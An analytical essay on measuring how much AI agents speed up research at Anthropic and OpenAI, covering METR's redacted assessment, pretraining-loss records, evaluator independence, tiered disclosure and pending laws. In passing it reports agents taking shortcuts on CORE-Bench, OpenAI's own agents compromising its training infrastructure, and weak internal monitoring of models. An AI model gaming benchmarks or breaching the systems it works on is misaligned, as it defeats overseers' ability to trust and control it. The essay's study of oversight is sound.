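Hiring is a less convincing explanation. To double its progress through hiring alone, Anthropic would need about 3.5 times as many researchers as its earlier trend implied, under the same formula. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up the research this much. New colleagues add training and coordination work that isn't needed when existing researchers work faster.

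Developers can train models on tasks that resemble benchmark tests, which could raise AECI without a matching gain in ability. Such training is easiest for checkable work, the kind AECI covers. METR lists this overfitting among the reasons its estimate may be too high. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would help explain why the estimate changes so much when Anthropic's models are included.

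The choice of baseline may be the most serious problem. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the ECI also roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. OpenAI had trained these with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for good answers. Anthropic's progress also doubled in speed once, about a year later, so the cause might just be the same change in training methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models.

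This explanation fits the public data well. It accounts for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. A company's pace can also evidently double without agents, since those of 2024 were too weak to have caused OpenAI's acceleration. But the explanation doesn't address the evidence that METR saw and could not publish. METR also accepts that non-AI factors helped start the acceleration, and its 80% figure is about what keeps progress fast now. A new training method might bring easy gains that fade, and agents might then become the main cause of fast progress, but the index can't show when that change happened.

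The choice of baseline matters for Anthropic's safety policy. One of the policy's thresholds applies when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Doubling the rate of an unusually slow period wouldn't be enough. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

A second line of evidence comes from pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

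loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

In November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on its own held-out code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

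Training for particular benchmarks is unlikely to explain this, and a late start in reinforcement learning can't. But the baseline is a problem here too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The ratio is large partly because it divides by that small change. If the loss had fallen by 0.05 a year before 2026, which is still modest, recent progress would be three times as fast as before instead of seven times.

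gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that requires no help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After fixing its pretraining problems, the company could apply the ideas its researchers had built up and then use computing power that had been waiting for a working method. gw calls this the explanation to beat, and it does fit the sudden break better than a gradual improvement in agents would. It becomes less persuasive the longer the steep fall continues, since a backlog of ideas runs out.

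The measurements also have weaknesses. OpenAI says it had little held-out data, and Mowshowitz warns that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. That correction would matter most for the early part of the record, since the change came with GPT-4o.

A lower loss also doesn't translate directly into better research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3. The two models had about the same loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who published the company's loss curve in December, also stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

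In 2026 the mismatch goes the other way. OpenAI's loss breaks sharply from its trend, but the ECI and another capability index, MCI, do not break from theirs. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports a possible explanation from a METR research note of 5 December. METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a gain in prediction need not appear in scores at the same rate. Until someone tests this, the loss record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026, but weaker evidence that its models as a whole did.

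The record doesn't show why the loss began to fall faster, either. The pretraining insights that OpenAI's researchers partly credited to Codex were for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came months later.

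## Who runs the measurements now, and what can outsiders check?

Most figures on what agents do inside AI companies come from the companies themselves, and outsiders can check few of them. Independent researchers publish more of their evidence, but they usually test models that are already on sale. METR assessed Anthropic independently and with deep access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

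### Five things a developer may control

Even when someone else runs a measurement, the developer of the agents may control parts of it.

| Under the developer's control | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Outsiders get an older or more restricted version | Staff use new models before the public can |
| The tasks | The tasks suit the agents | OpenAI's success rates cover only work that its researchers chose to delegate |
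| The scoring | A lenient judge raises every score | A Claude model rates Claude's part in Anthropic's work |
| The data | Nobody else can recount or reclassify the work | Anthropic's sample of 15,000 tasks came partly from internal messages |
| The decision to publish | Unwelcome results stay private | OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 mathematics problems |

A company that controls publication can mislead people even if everything else is honest. Suppose it lets outsiders run four fair tests, each equally likely to produce a favorable or unfavorable result, and can veto any of the reports. If it vetoes every unfavorable report, there is a 94% chance that readers will see at least one favorable result and no unfavorable ones.

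OpenAI controlled all five in its report on its own researchers. CRUX gave agents the questions from unpublished papers, and the developers controlled only the models.

### Six measurements compared

| Measurement | Who ran it | Who paid | Models it reached | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's report on its researchers | OpenAI | OpenAI | The agents its staff use | Summary figures, but not the tasks, logs or data |
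| METR's assessment of Anthropic | METR | METR's donors, with free model use from Anthropic | Records of released and unreleased models | A redacted report, but not the internal data |
| CRUX | Kirgis and colleagues | Unclear | Released models | The research questions and the experts' reviews |
| ReplicatorBench | Center for Open Science and three universities | Coefficient Giving | Four older released models | Tasks, code and data |
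| *Into the Unknown* | Lee and colleagues, with ten scientists | Unclear | Nine agents on released models | Papers and agents' files, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed |
| AstaBench | Ai2 | Ai2 | Released models and Ai2's own agents | Tasks and code |

A measurement can be open without being independent. Anyone can rerun AstaBench, but Ai2 chose its tasks and scoring and also enters its own agents. This is a conflict of interest when Ai2's agents compete with other people's, but it matters much less when comparing Claude with GPT, since Ai2 makes neither. METR's assessment was independent in that METR controlled the methods and conclusions, but outsiders can't repeat the work.

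ReplicatorBench is open and independent of the developers whose models it tested, but those models are well behind today's best. So far, outsiders have needed a company's cooperation to get up-to-date evidence about research inside it.

Access to logs can matter as much as access to tasks. A table of scores would not have revealed the shortcuts in CORE-Bench or the misattributed numbers in *Into the Unknown*.

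### Relying on what developers disclose

Researchers without special access have to use what companies publish. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information, from price to safety tests, on each of 30 widely used agents. They searched public documents, websites and demos, but did not test the agents themselves.

Of the Index's 1,350 fields, 227 had no public information. Most of the gaps were in safety, where 135 of 240 fields were empty. Only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying model. A developer may still have done testing where a field is empty, since the Index uses a separate label when it has confirmed that something is absent.

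Staufer and colleagues also gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. About a quarter replied, but only 4 of the 30 made substantive comments, so contacting the companies added little to what was already public.

The Index leaves out many of the agents that do research, because it excludes products that companies use only internally and agents built for a single field. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed a good deal about their internal agents in 2026, but they chose which figures to release.

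### The terms of METR's work at Anthropic

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that METR got more access to Anthropic's internal data and staff than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

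Anthropic did not pay METR. The Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donations fund METR and that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations. METR does accept free use of models, and in this case it used them mostly for data analysis. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given METR access and tokens, so it could probably manage without any one company's tokens.

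METR could not get this access elsewhere, because only Anthropic can let someone study Anthropic's records. METR acknowledges that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One member of the team also had a personal conflict of interest, having discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

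Despite these pressures, METR has published several criticisms of Anthropic's evidence. Readers can't know whether it would have worded any of them more strongly if it didn't need to be invited back.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and to say whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A table in the assessment describes it only in general terms, so readers don't know what it showed.

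Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a rival would want to know what speeds up or holds back its research. But the same reason covers nearly everything that would help an outsider judge the acceleration of that research, so a company could give it in good faith and still leave the public with very little information.

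The loss matters more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have settled on 1.4 instead of 2 from the same evidence.

### Vetoes, redactions and standards

Earlier terms formally gave Anthropic more power. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had worked only from its internal risk report, so they had much less to reveal than the team that studied acceleration. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness, because a company has nothing to redact if the evaluator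 saw nothing secret.

That veto no longer exists. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access", and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot block the team's conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment.

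In the same story, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatability is the hardest of the three to achieve. A second team could run ReplicatorBench now, but it could check METR's conclusions only if Anthropic gave it access too.

Definitions of independence vary. Anthropic's announcement says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part. The operational part is harder for any evaluator to meet, because one who works in a company's offices, on its computers and with its data, depends on that company at least during the job.

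The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. A common minimum would help readers compare evaluations whose terms otherwise differ. Meeting it wouldn't show that an evaluator reached the right answer, and a report could presumably meet a standard for disclosing its terms while keeping most of its evidence private.

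More companies may soon have to agree on such terms. According to Anthropic, the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Chan and Huamani report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the idea of giving evaluators employee-like access.

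### What the public risk report left out

Anthropic publishes risk reports about its models, and METR has been able to compare public and private versions. In the public report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* describes a less certain private version. The central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered an overall speed-up of more than twofold plausible.

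The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to a doubling. Suppose the best guess was 1.9, with a typical error of 0.3 in either direction. The chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would then be about 37%, or somewhat less if the guess was more likely to be too high. A reader told only "not yet" would probably have put the chance near zero. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about a doubling.

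METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative and, as quoted by Chan and Huamani, wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

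The review came out on 5 November, 12 weeks after the risk report. That is a long delay if progress has doubled in speed, but without METR's access the public might never have learned of the gap. Anthropic also let METR describe the gap, which is some evidence that a company with redaction rights won't always use them to suppress unflattering findings.

Private evidence also mattered in earlier reviews. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. On the evidence in that report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. In October, examples withheld from the public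 version of the August report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### The lag behind internal models

Outsiders mostly test models after release, when the developer's staff may already have used them for months. Even METR's regular capability tests, including those in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), cover public models. Outsiders' results therefore lag behind a model's first internal use by the time until its release, plus the time needed to run the test and publish it.

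If capability doubles at a steady rate, the size of the error is easy to work out:

internal level / tested level = 2^(lag / doubling time)

Suppose staff get a model 90 days before the public does, and an outside test takes another 30 days. METR estimates that time horizons have recently doubled every 89 to 131 days. With a lag of 120 days, the best internal model would have a time horizon 1.9 to 2.5 times as long as the newly published one. This assumes that internal models follow the same trend as public ones, which outsiders usually can't confirm.

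In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Such a model can help build its successors without appearing in a public benchmark. Models missing from public benchmarks can also change the apparent trend, as Mowshowitz argued about the jump at Mythos.

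METR could use internal data to place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, based on the day most Anthropic employees got access. That date shows more accurately than a launch date when a model could start to affect research, but companies don't normally publish it.

Outsiders have occasionally tested internal models directly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how staff used AI and how fast progress was going. The autumn assessment at Anthropic relied on records and interviews rather than model tests, but it examined the causes of the acceleration in much more depth.

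The pilot fits a plan in METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) to assess each company as a whole periodically, rather than one model at a time. Periodic assessments can include models that have no release date. They still depend on each company agreeing to take part and telling METR which of its models is the most capable.

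## Should measurement be open and independent of developers?

Measurement should mostly be open and independent of developers. The public should be able to see the methods and results, and outsiders should run the measurements that public decisions depend on. But publishing test tasks while they are in use can spoil the test, and some company data could help rivals or expose staff, so part of the evidence should go only to auditors and governments.

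Openness and independence can partly substitute for each other. Readers need to know little about who produced a figure if they can inspect all the evidence behind it, but they have to trust its producers if they see only the conclusion.

### Four combinations

| | Outsiders can inspect all or part of it | Outsiders can inspect very little |
|---|---|---|
| Developers don't control it | ReplicatorBench, whose tasks, code and data are public | NIST's tests on unseen data in a sealed environment |
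| The developer controls it | OpenAI's figures on its researchers' use of agents (partly open) | The staff survey behind Anthropic's February risk report |

Openness and independence are both matters of degree. For example, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to the wording and method of their review after Anthropic commented on it. They report that none of their conclusions changed, and a developer's comments can correct mistakes.

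### The case for independence

A company that sells agents benefits from reporting a high figure for what they do. It may instead benefit from a low figure if a high one would trigger a safety rule, and Anthropic's policy sets such a threshold at about a doubling of research speed. Readers don't know which way a company would lean, so they can't correct its figures by subtracting a fixed amount. There is no evidence that Anthropic understated the speed-up when it said in August that it was "not yet" twofold, but readers couldn't rule this out until METR reported on the private version.

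Publicity also tends to reach more people than later corrections do. ICML's *AI for Science*, the description of a workshop at that machine-learning conference, argues that without shared definitions and meaningful benchmarks, "we cannot separate marketing from milestones". Yet it also credits the A-Lab with making "novel compounds" in 17 days, although outside chemists had disputed their novelty in 2024.

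Comparing companies is another job for outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic sort their agents' tasks differently, so their success rates can't show whose agents do more. Epoch AI hopes its list of research tasks will give companies a common vocabulary for their reports. Companies could still apply the list differently, but a single team that rated a sample of work at each company would avoid that. METR plans to do something similar for risk by combining its assessments of individual companies into public assessments of the whole industry.

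Independent measurement matters most when the result determines what a company may do. Chan and colleagues expect that policymakers may have to choose reporting requirements, minimum levels of human involvement in AI research, and thresholds for regulation. Suppose a law required extra safeguards once people made fewer than a tenth of the decisions in a company's research. A company that did its own counting could avoid the safeguards by not counting an agent's choice of file name as a decision, which would raise people's share.

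### The case for openness

Outsiders who can see the evidence find mistakes in it. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 errors in CORE-Bench's tasks, and the published files from *Into the Unknown* let a second team trace the source of the unsupported numbers. Outsiders can also check data that a developer publishes. After OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in November, METR calculated how much faster the loss was falling, and others soon objected that the earlier period was a poor baseline. Outsiders could not debate the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment in the same way.

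Cotra (2026), *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, makes a broader case for publication. Companies find it socially and legally hard to share details with competitors in private, so they learn about one another's safety practices mainly from what each publishes. Publication also brings in scientists who gain much less than company staff from going faster. And it lets everyone judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they could form their own views on the difficult scientific questions.

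Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, and the arguments don't all apply equally well to measuring research. The argument about judging evaluators applies, but helping companies learn from each other could do harm as well as good here, because rivals could use detailed evidence about why one company's research sped up to speed up their own.

Cotra also thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' claims, because most are too imprecise to confirm or refute. For example, an auditor could confirm that OpenAI's automated research intern met the company's own definition, but the public would still not know how often the system succeeds on a three-day task. Publishing that success rate would be more useful than certifying that the definition was met.

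The instructions behind a figure need to be public as well. A Claude model applying a rating scale rated 26% of Anthropic's research work in August as led by Claude. A small change in the model's instructions, such as whether approving a plan without reading it counts as supervision, could move a lot of work from one level to another. Evaluators don't always publish this kind of detail either. Cotra says that METR described its methods in its report on a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, but did not share its prompts or code. In a comment on *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a reader asked for all the prompts in CRUX's scaffold, because the agents' poor use of time and money may come from the scaffold as much as from the model.

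### What publication can spoil

Publishing a test's tasks risks contamination, but keeping them secret prevents outsiders from finding the faulty ones. Neither choice works well for a test's whole life, so many of the better designs change what is public over time.

A test can also speed up the thing it measures. A public research task with an automatic score is almost ready-made training material, since an agent can practise on the task with the score as its reward. Falck and colleagues trained a model this way to replicate papers, using a judge's scores. But developers already build many such tasks for themselves, so one more public set probably adds little. The objection also applies much less to measures of participation, because a record of how researchers spent their week gives a model nothing to practise on.

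Published figures might instead speed up research by alarming competitors. OpenAI's proposal for a US federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), takes the opposite view, that a lack of shared measurements and transparency could intensify competition. Both effects seem plausible, since a company may hurry whether it learns or only suspects that a rival has doubled its pace.

The most serious objection to openness is that rivals could use the data. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the unredacted METR report. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the redacted information could accelerate other AI developers (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard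 for others to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne accepted that there is a case for not publishing the material but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument seems right, because White's reason concerns other AI developers and a parliamentary committee isn't one, so the only remaining risk is that the material leaks.

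That risk is real. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Developers' systems are also vulnerable. In July, OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure after discovering that its own agents had compromised it. The danger of leaks is a better reason to limit the number of copies and protect them well than to withhold the evidence from everyone.

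Some data could also expose staff. Anthropic's index of research tasks drew on internal messages, which employees presumably didn't write for outsiders. Epoch AI suggests sorting usage logs into categories such as "writing experiment code", much as Anthropic's Clio system studies how people use AI while preserving their privacy. Outsiders would then see totals instead of messages. But if only two people at a company do a certain kind of work, the total for that work still describes them.

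### What outside evaluators lack

Outside evaluators may get lower scores from a model than its developer can. Changing the scaffold alone raised GPT-5.4's score on CORE-Bench from 51% to 95%, and a developer has had months to learn what suits its model. The developer could supply the scaffold and settings while the outside evaluators control the tasks and do the scoring. If the evaluators also publish the result from their own scaffold, readers can see how much the developer's setup changed the score.

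Even skilled outside evaluators cannot test a model that only the developer's staff can use, so they need access to unreleased models, by agreement or by law.

Good measurement is also expensive, mostly because of labour. METR's assessment of Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. The CRUX team spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs of two projects. Computing is cheaper. Each CRUX agent had a $3,000 budget for model use, about as much as the median OpenAI researcher used in a day and a quarter in October. AI companies can easily afford such tests, but few universities could run dozens of them a year.

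Evaluators also have funders, social ties and opinions that could influence their work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic except what the company can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were held to the standards that apply to accountants.

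Gyges was writing in September, before Anthropic announced terms that prevent it from blocking the embedded team's conclusions. The complaint about authority still holds, because Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily and can presumably end it. The effect of the social ties is harder to assess. They did not stop METR from writing in May that Anthropic's February report failed to support its conclusion adequately, but nobody can tell whether they softened the wording. METR would be hard to replace, because few people understand how companies train frontier models without knowing anyone who does it. It also assists the European AI Office and works with the UK's AI Security Institute, so several governments rely partly on the same small organisation.

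When an evaluator's trustworthiness is in doubt, Cotra proposes publishing the evidence so that others can check it. This is hardest to do with the most sensitive evidence, such as evidence of what made research faster inside a company. Measurements that rely on such evidence therefore need the strictest rules on independence.

### Designs between fully public and fully private

**Held-out tasks** can be combined with published methods. Suppose a test has 200 tasks and its makers publish a random 100. A year later, a new model solves 80 of the public tasks and 65 of the private ones. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so the model has probably benefited from the published tasks, and 65% is the better estimate of its ability. Meanwhile, outsiders can check the public tasks for errors, and the makers can release the private ones once they have written replacements.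 Shadow evaluations have a delayed release built in, because the question is secret during the test and becomes public when the scientists publish their paper, but each question can be used only once.

**Tiered disclosure** gives different material to different people. The objections above suggest a division along these lines:

| Material | Reason to limit access | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
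| Definitions, rating instructions, monthly totals | Very little | Everyone |
| Test tasks | Developers could train on them | Outside testers, then everyone once the tasks are retired |
| Training methods, research bottlenecks | Rivals could use them | Embedded evaluators, and governments in confidence |
| Staff messages, full agent logs | They expose individuals | Evaluators working on the company's own systems |

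Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly with companies' figures combined into industry totals. The reports could include AI's use in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts the research process, and how companies divide their computing power. The researchers also suggest that non-profit groups use public sources to estimate what they can, such as the number of researchers a company employs.

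Combined figures conceal less about each company when an industry has few companies. If three companies jointly report that agents lead an average of 30% of their research, a company whose own share is 20% can work out that the other two average 35%. With only two companies, each could work out the other's exact figure.

**Preregistration** would stop evaluators from choosing a method after seeing the results. Reasonable analyses put the acceleration at Anthropic anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so an evaluator who could choose among them might report almost no change or almost a tripling. Companies could also preregister their goals. OpenAI aims to create an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it could announce now which tasks the system must do, how often it must succeed and which outsider will judge it. Agents change so fast that a measure chosen in January may miss the most important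 development by August, so evaluators would also need to be free to run unplanned analyses, labelled as such.

**Evaluators with differing views** can make up for missing evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan want people who disagree with them on CRUX's core team. Similarly, in a confidential assessment, two teams with opposite expectations could study the same private data and each write down an estimate before talking to the other. Readers would learn a good deal without seeing the data if both teams arrived at about 2, while estimates of 1.3 and 3 would show them that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

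**Pooled funding** would break the link between an evaluator's income and the company it evaluates. Developers could pay a compulsory fee into a common fund, and someone else could assign an evaluator to each developer. OpenAI's proposal includes part of this, letting CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, give grants to assessment organisations. But it would also have each large developer hire its own auditor every year. An auditor that depends on being rehired has a reason to be lenient, and certification by CAISI would screen out incompetent auditors more reliably than lenient ones.

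### What companies and their critics want

Both leading American developers now say they favour compulsory outside scrutiny. OpenAI wrote in September that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI has also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants regulators to make laboratories publish this progress and wants auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce safety standards.

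Critics doubt that OpenAI's lobbying matches these statements. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, cited OpenAI's attempts to weaken or block plans to require outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. The lobbying could be consistent with the statements if OpenAI prefers one national law to many state laws, and its own proposal would have Congress override state laws on the same risks. But if Congress passes nothing, companies would face no audit requirement in the states where these plans were defeated.

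Anthropic puts more weight on access for evaluators than on publication. It says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see that information and then share evidence and conclusions with the public. This is reasonable as long as the company doesn't redact too much of the evidence.

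Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in METR's assessment but accepts them if it could not have been released otherwise. He suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic to get the full report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper proposed.

With a subpoena, Congress could get evidence that METR never saw, without needing the company's consent. But it would single out the company that let evaluators in, which might discourage other companies from commissioning candid assessments. Members of Congress would also need expert help, since even the researchers at METR and Anthropic disagreed or were unsure about how to interpret the material. Requiring every large developer to report would provide similar information more regularly and without penalising cooperation.

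### What the law requires and what new laws might add

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider. It also calls for outside evaluators in many cases, but the full reports go to the AI Office, not to the public.

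California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. They must regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They may redact trade secrets from the published documents, but must describe and justify the redactions. New York's RAISE Act, whose duties begin in 2027, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

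None of these rules requires a company to publish how much of its research is done by agents or how much faster they make it, so a developer could comply with all of them without releasing a figure like Anthropic's 26%. OpenAI also treated such disclosure as voluntary in its September report, where it promised to continue it "even without such a requirement".

OpenAI's proposed federal law would go further. Companies would report publicly on their progress towards self-improvement and share measurements with CAISI. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check those measurements, along with the companies' internal use of highly capable models. CAISI would also evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes, not block a model. The assessors' findings would go to CAISI, and the companies' public reports could leave out trade secrets and proprietary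 information. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment would probably fit that exception, so public reports under the law could have equally large gaps. It would help if CAISI read the full version and approved each redaction.

A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the proposal presents its duties as parallel, although some of them can't work until others are in place. Comparable transparency reports, for example, depend on earlier steps that the proposal doesn't spell out. Measuring AI's part in research raises the same problem, because assessors can't check a company's progress until someone has defined it. OpenAI acknowledges that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure that progress.

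The same problem affects the proposals from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess risks, accept tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to stop AI development from becoming fully self-improving, and would govern the pace of frontier AI more generally. A legal requirement for embedded evaluators would answer part of Gyges' objection, because companies could no longer withdraw access at will. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that US legislation has largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January, even if the White House is unenthusiastic.

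A speed limit requires a reliable way to measure speed. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was moving at about 2 times the earlier pace, though 1.3 or 3 times would also have been unsurprising. If the law set the limit at twice the earlier pace, even an honest evaluator with full access to the company's records could not confidently say whether Anthropic had broken it.
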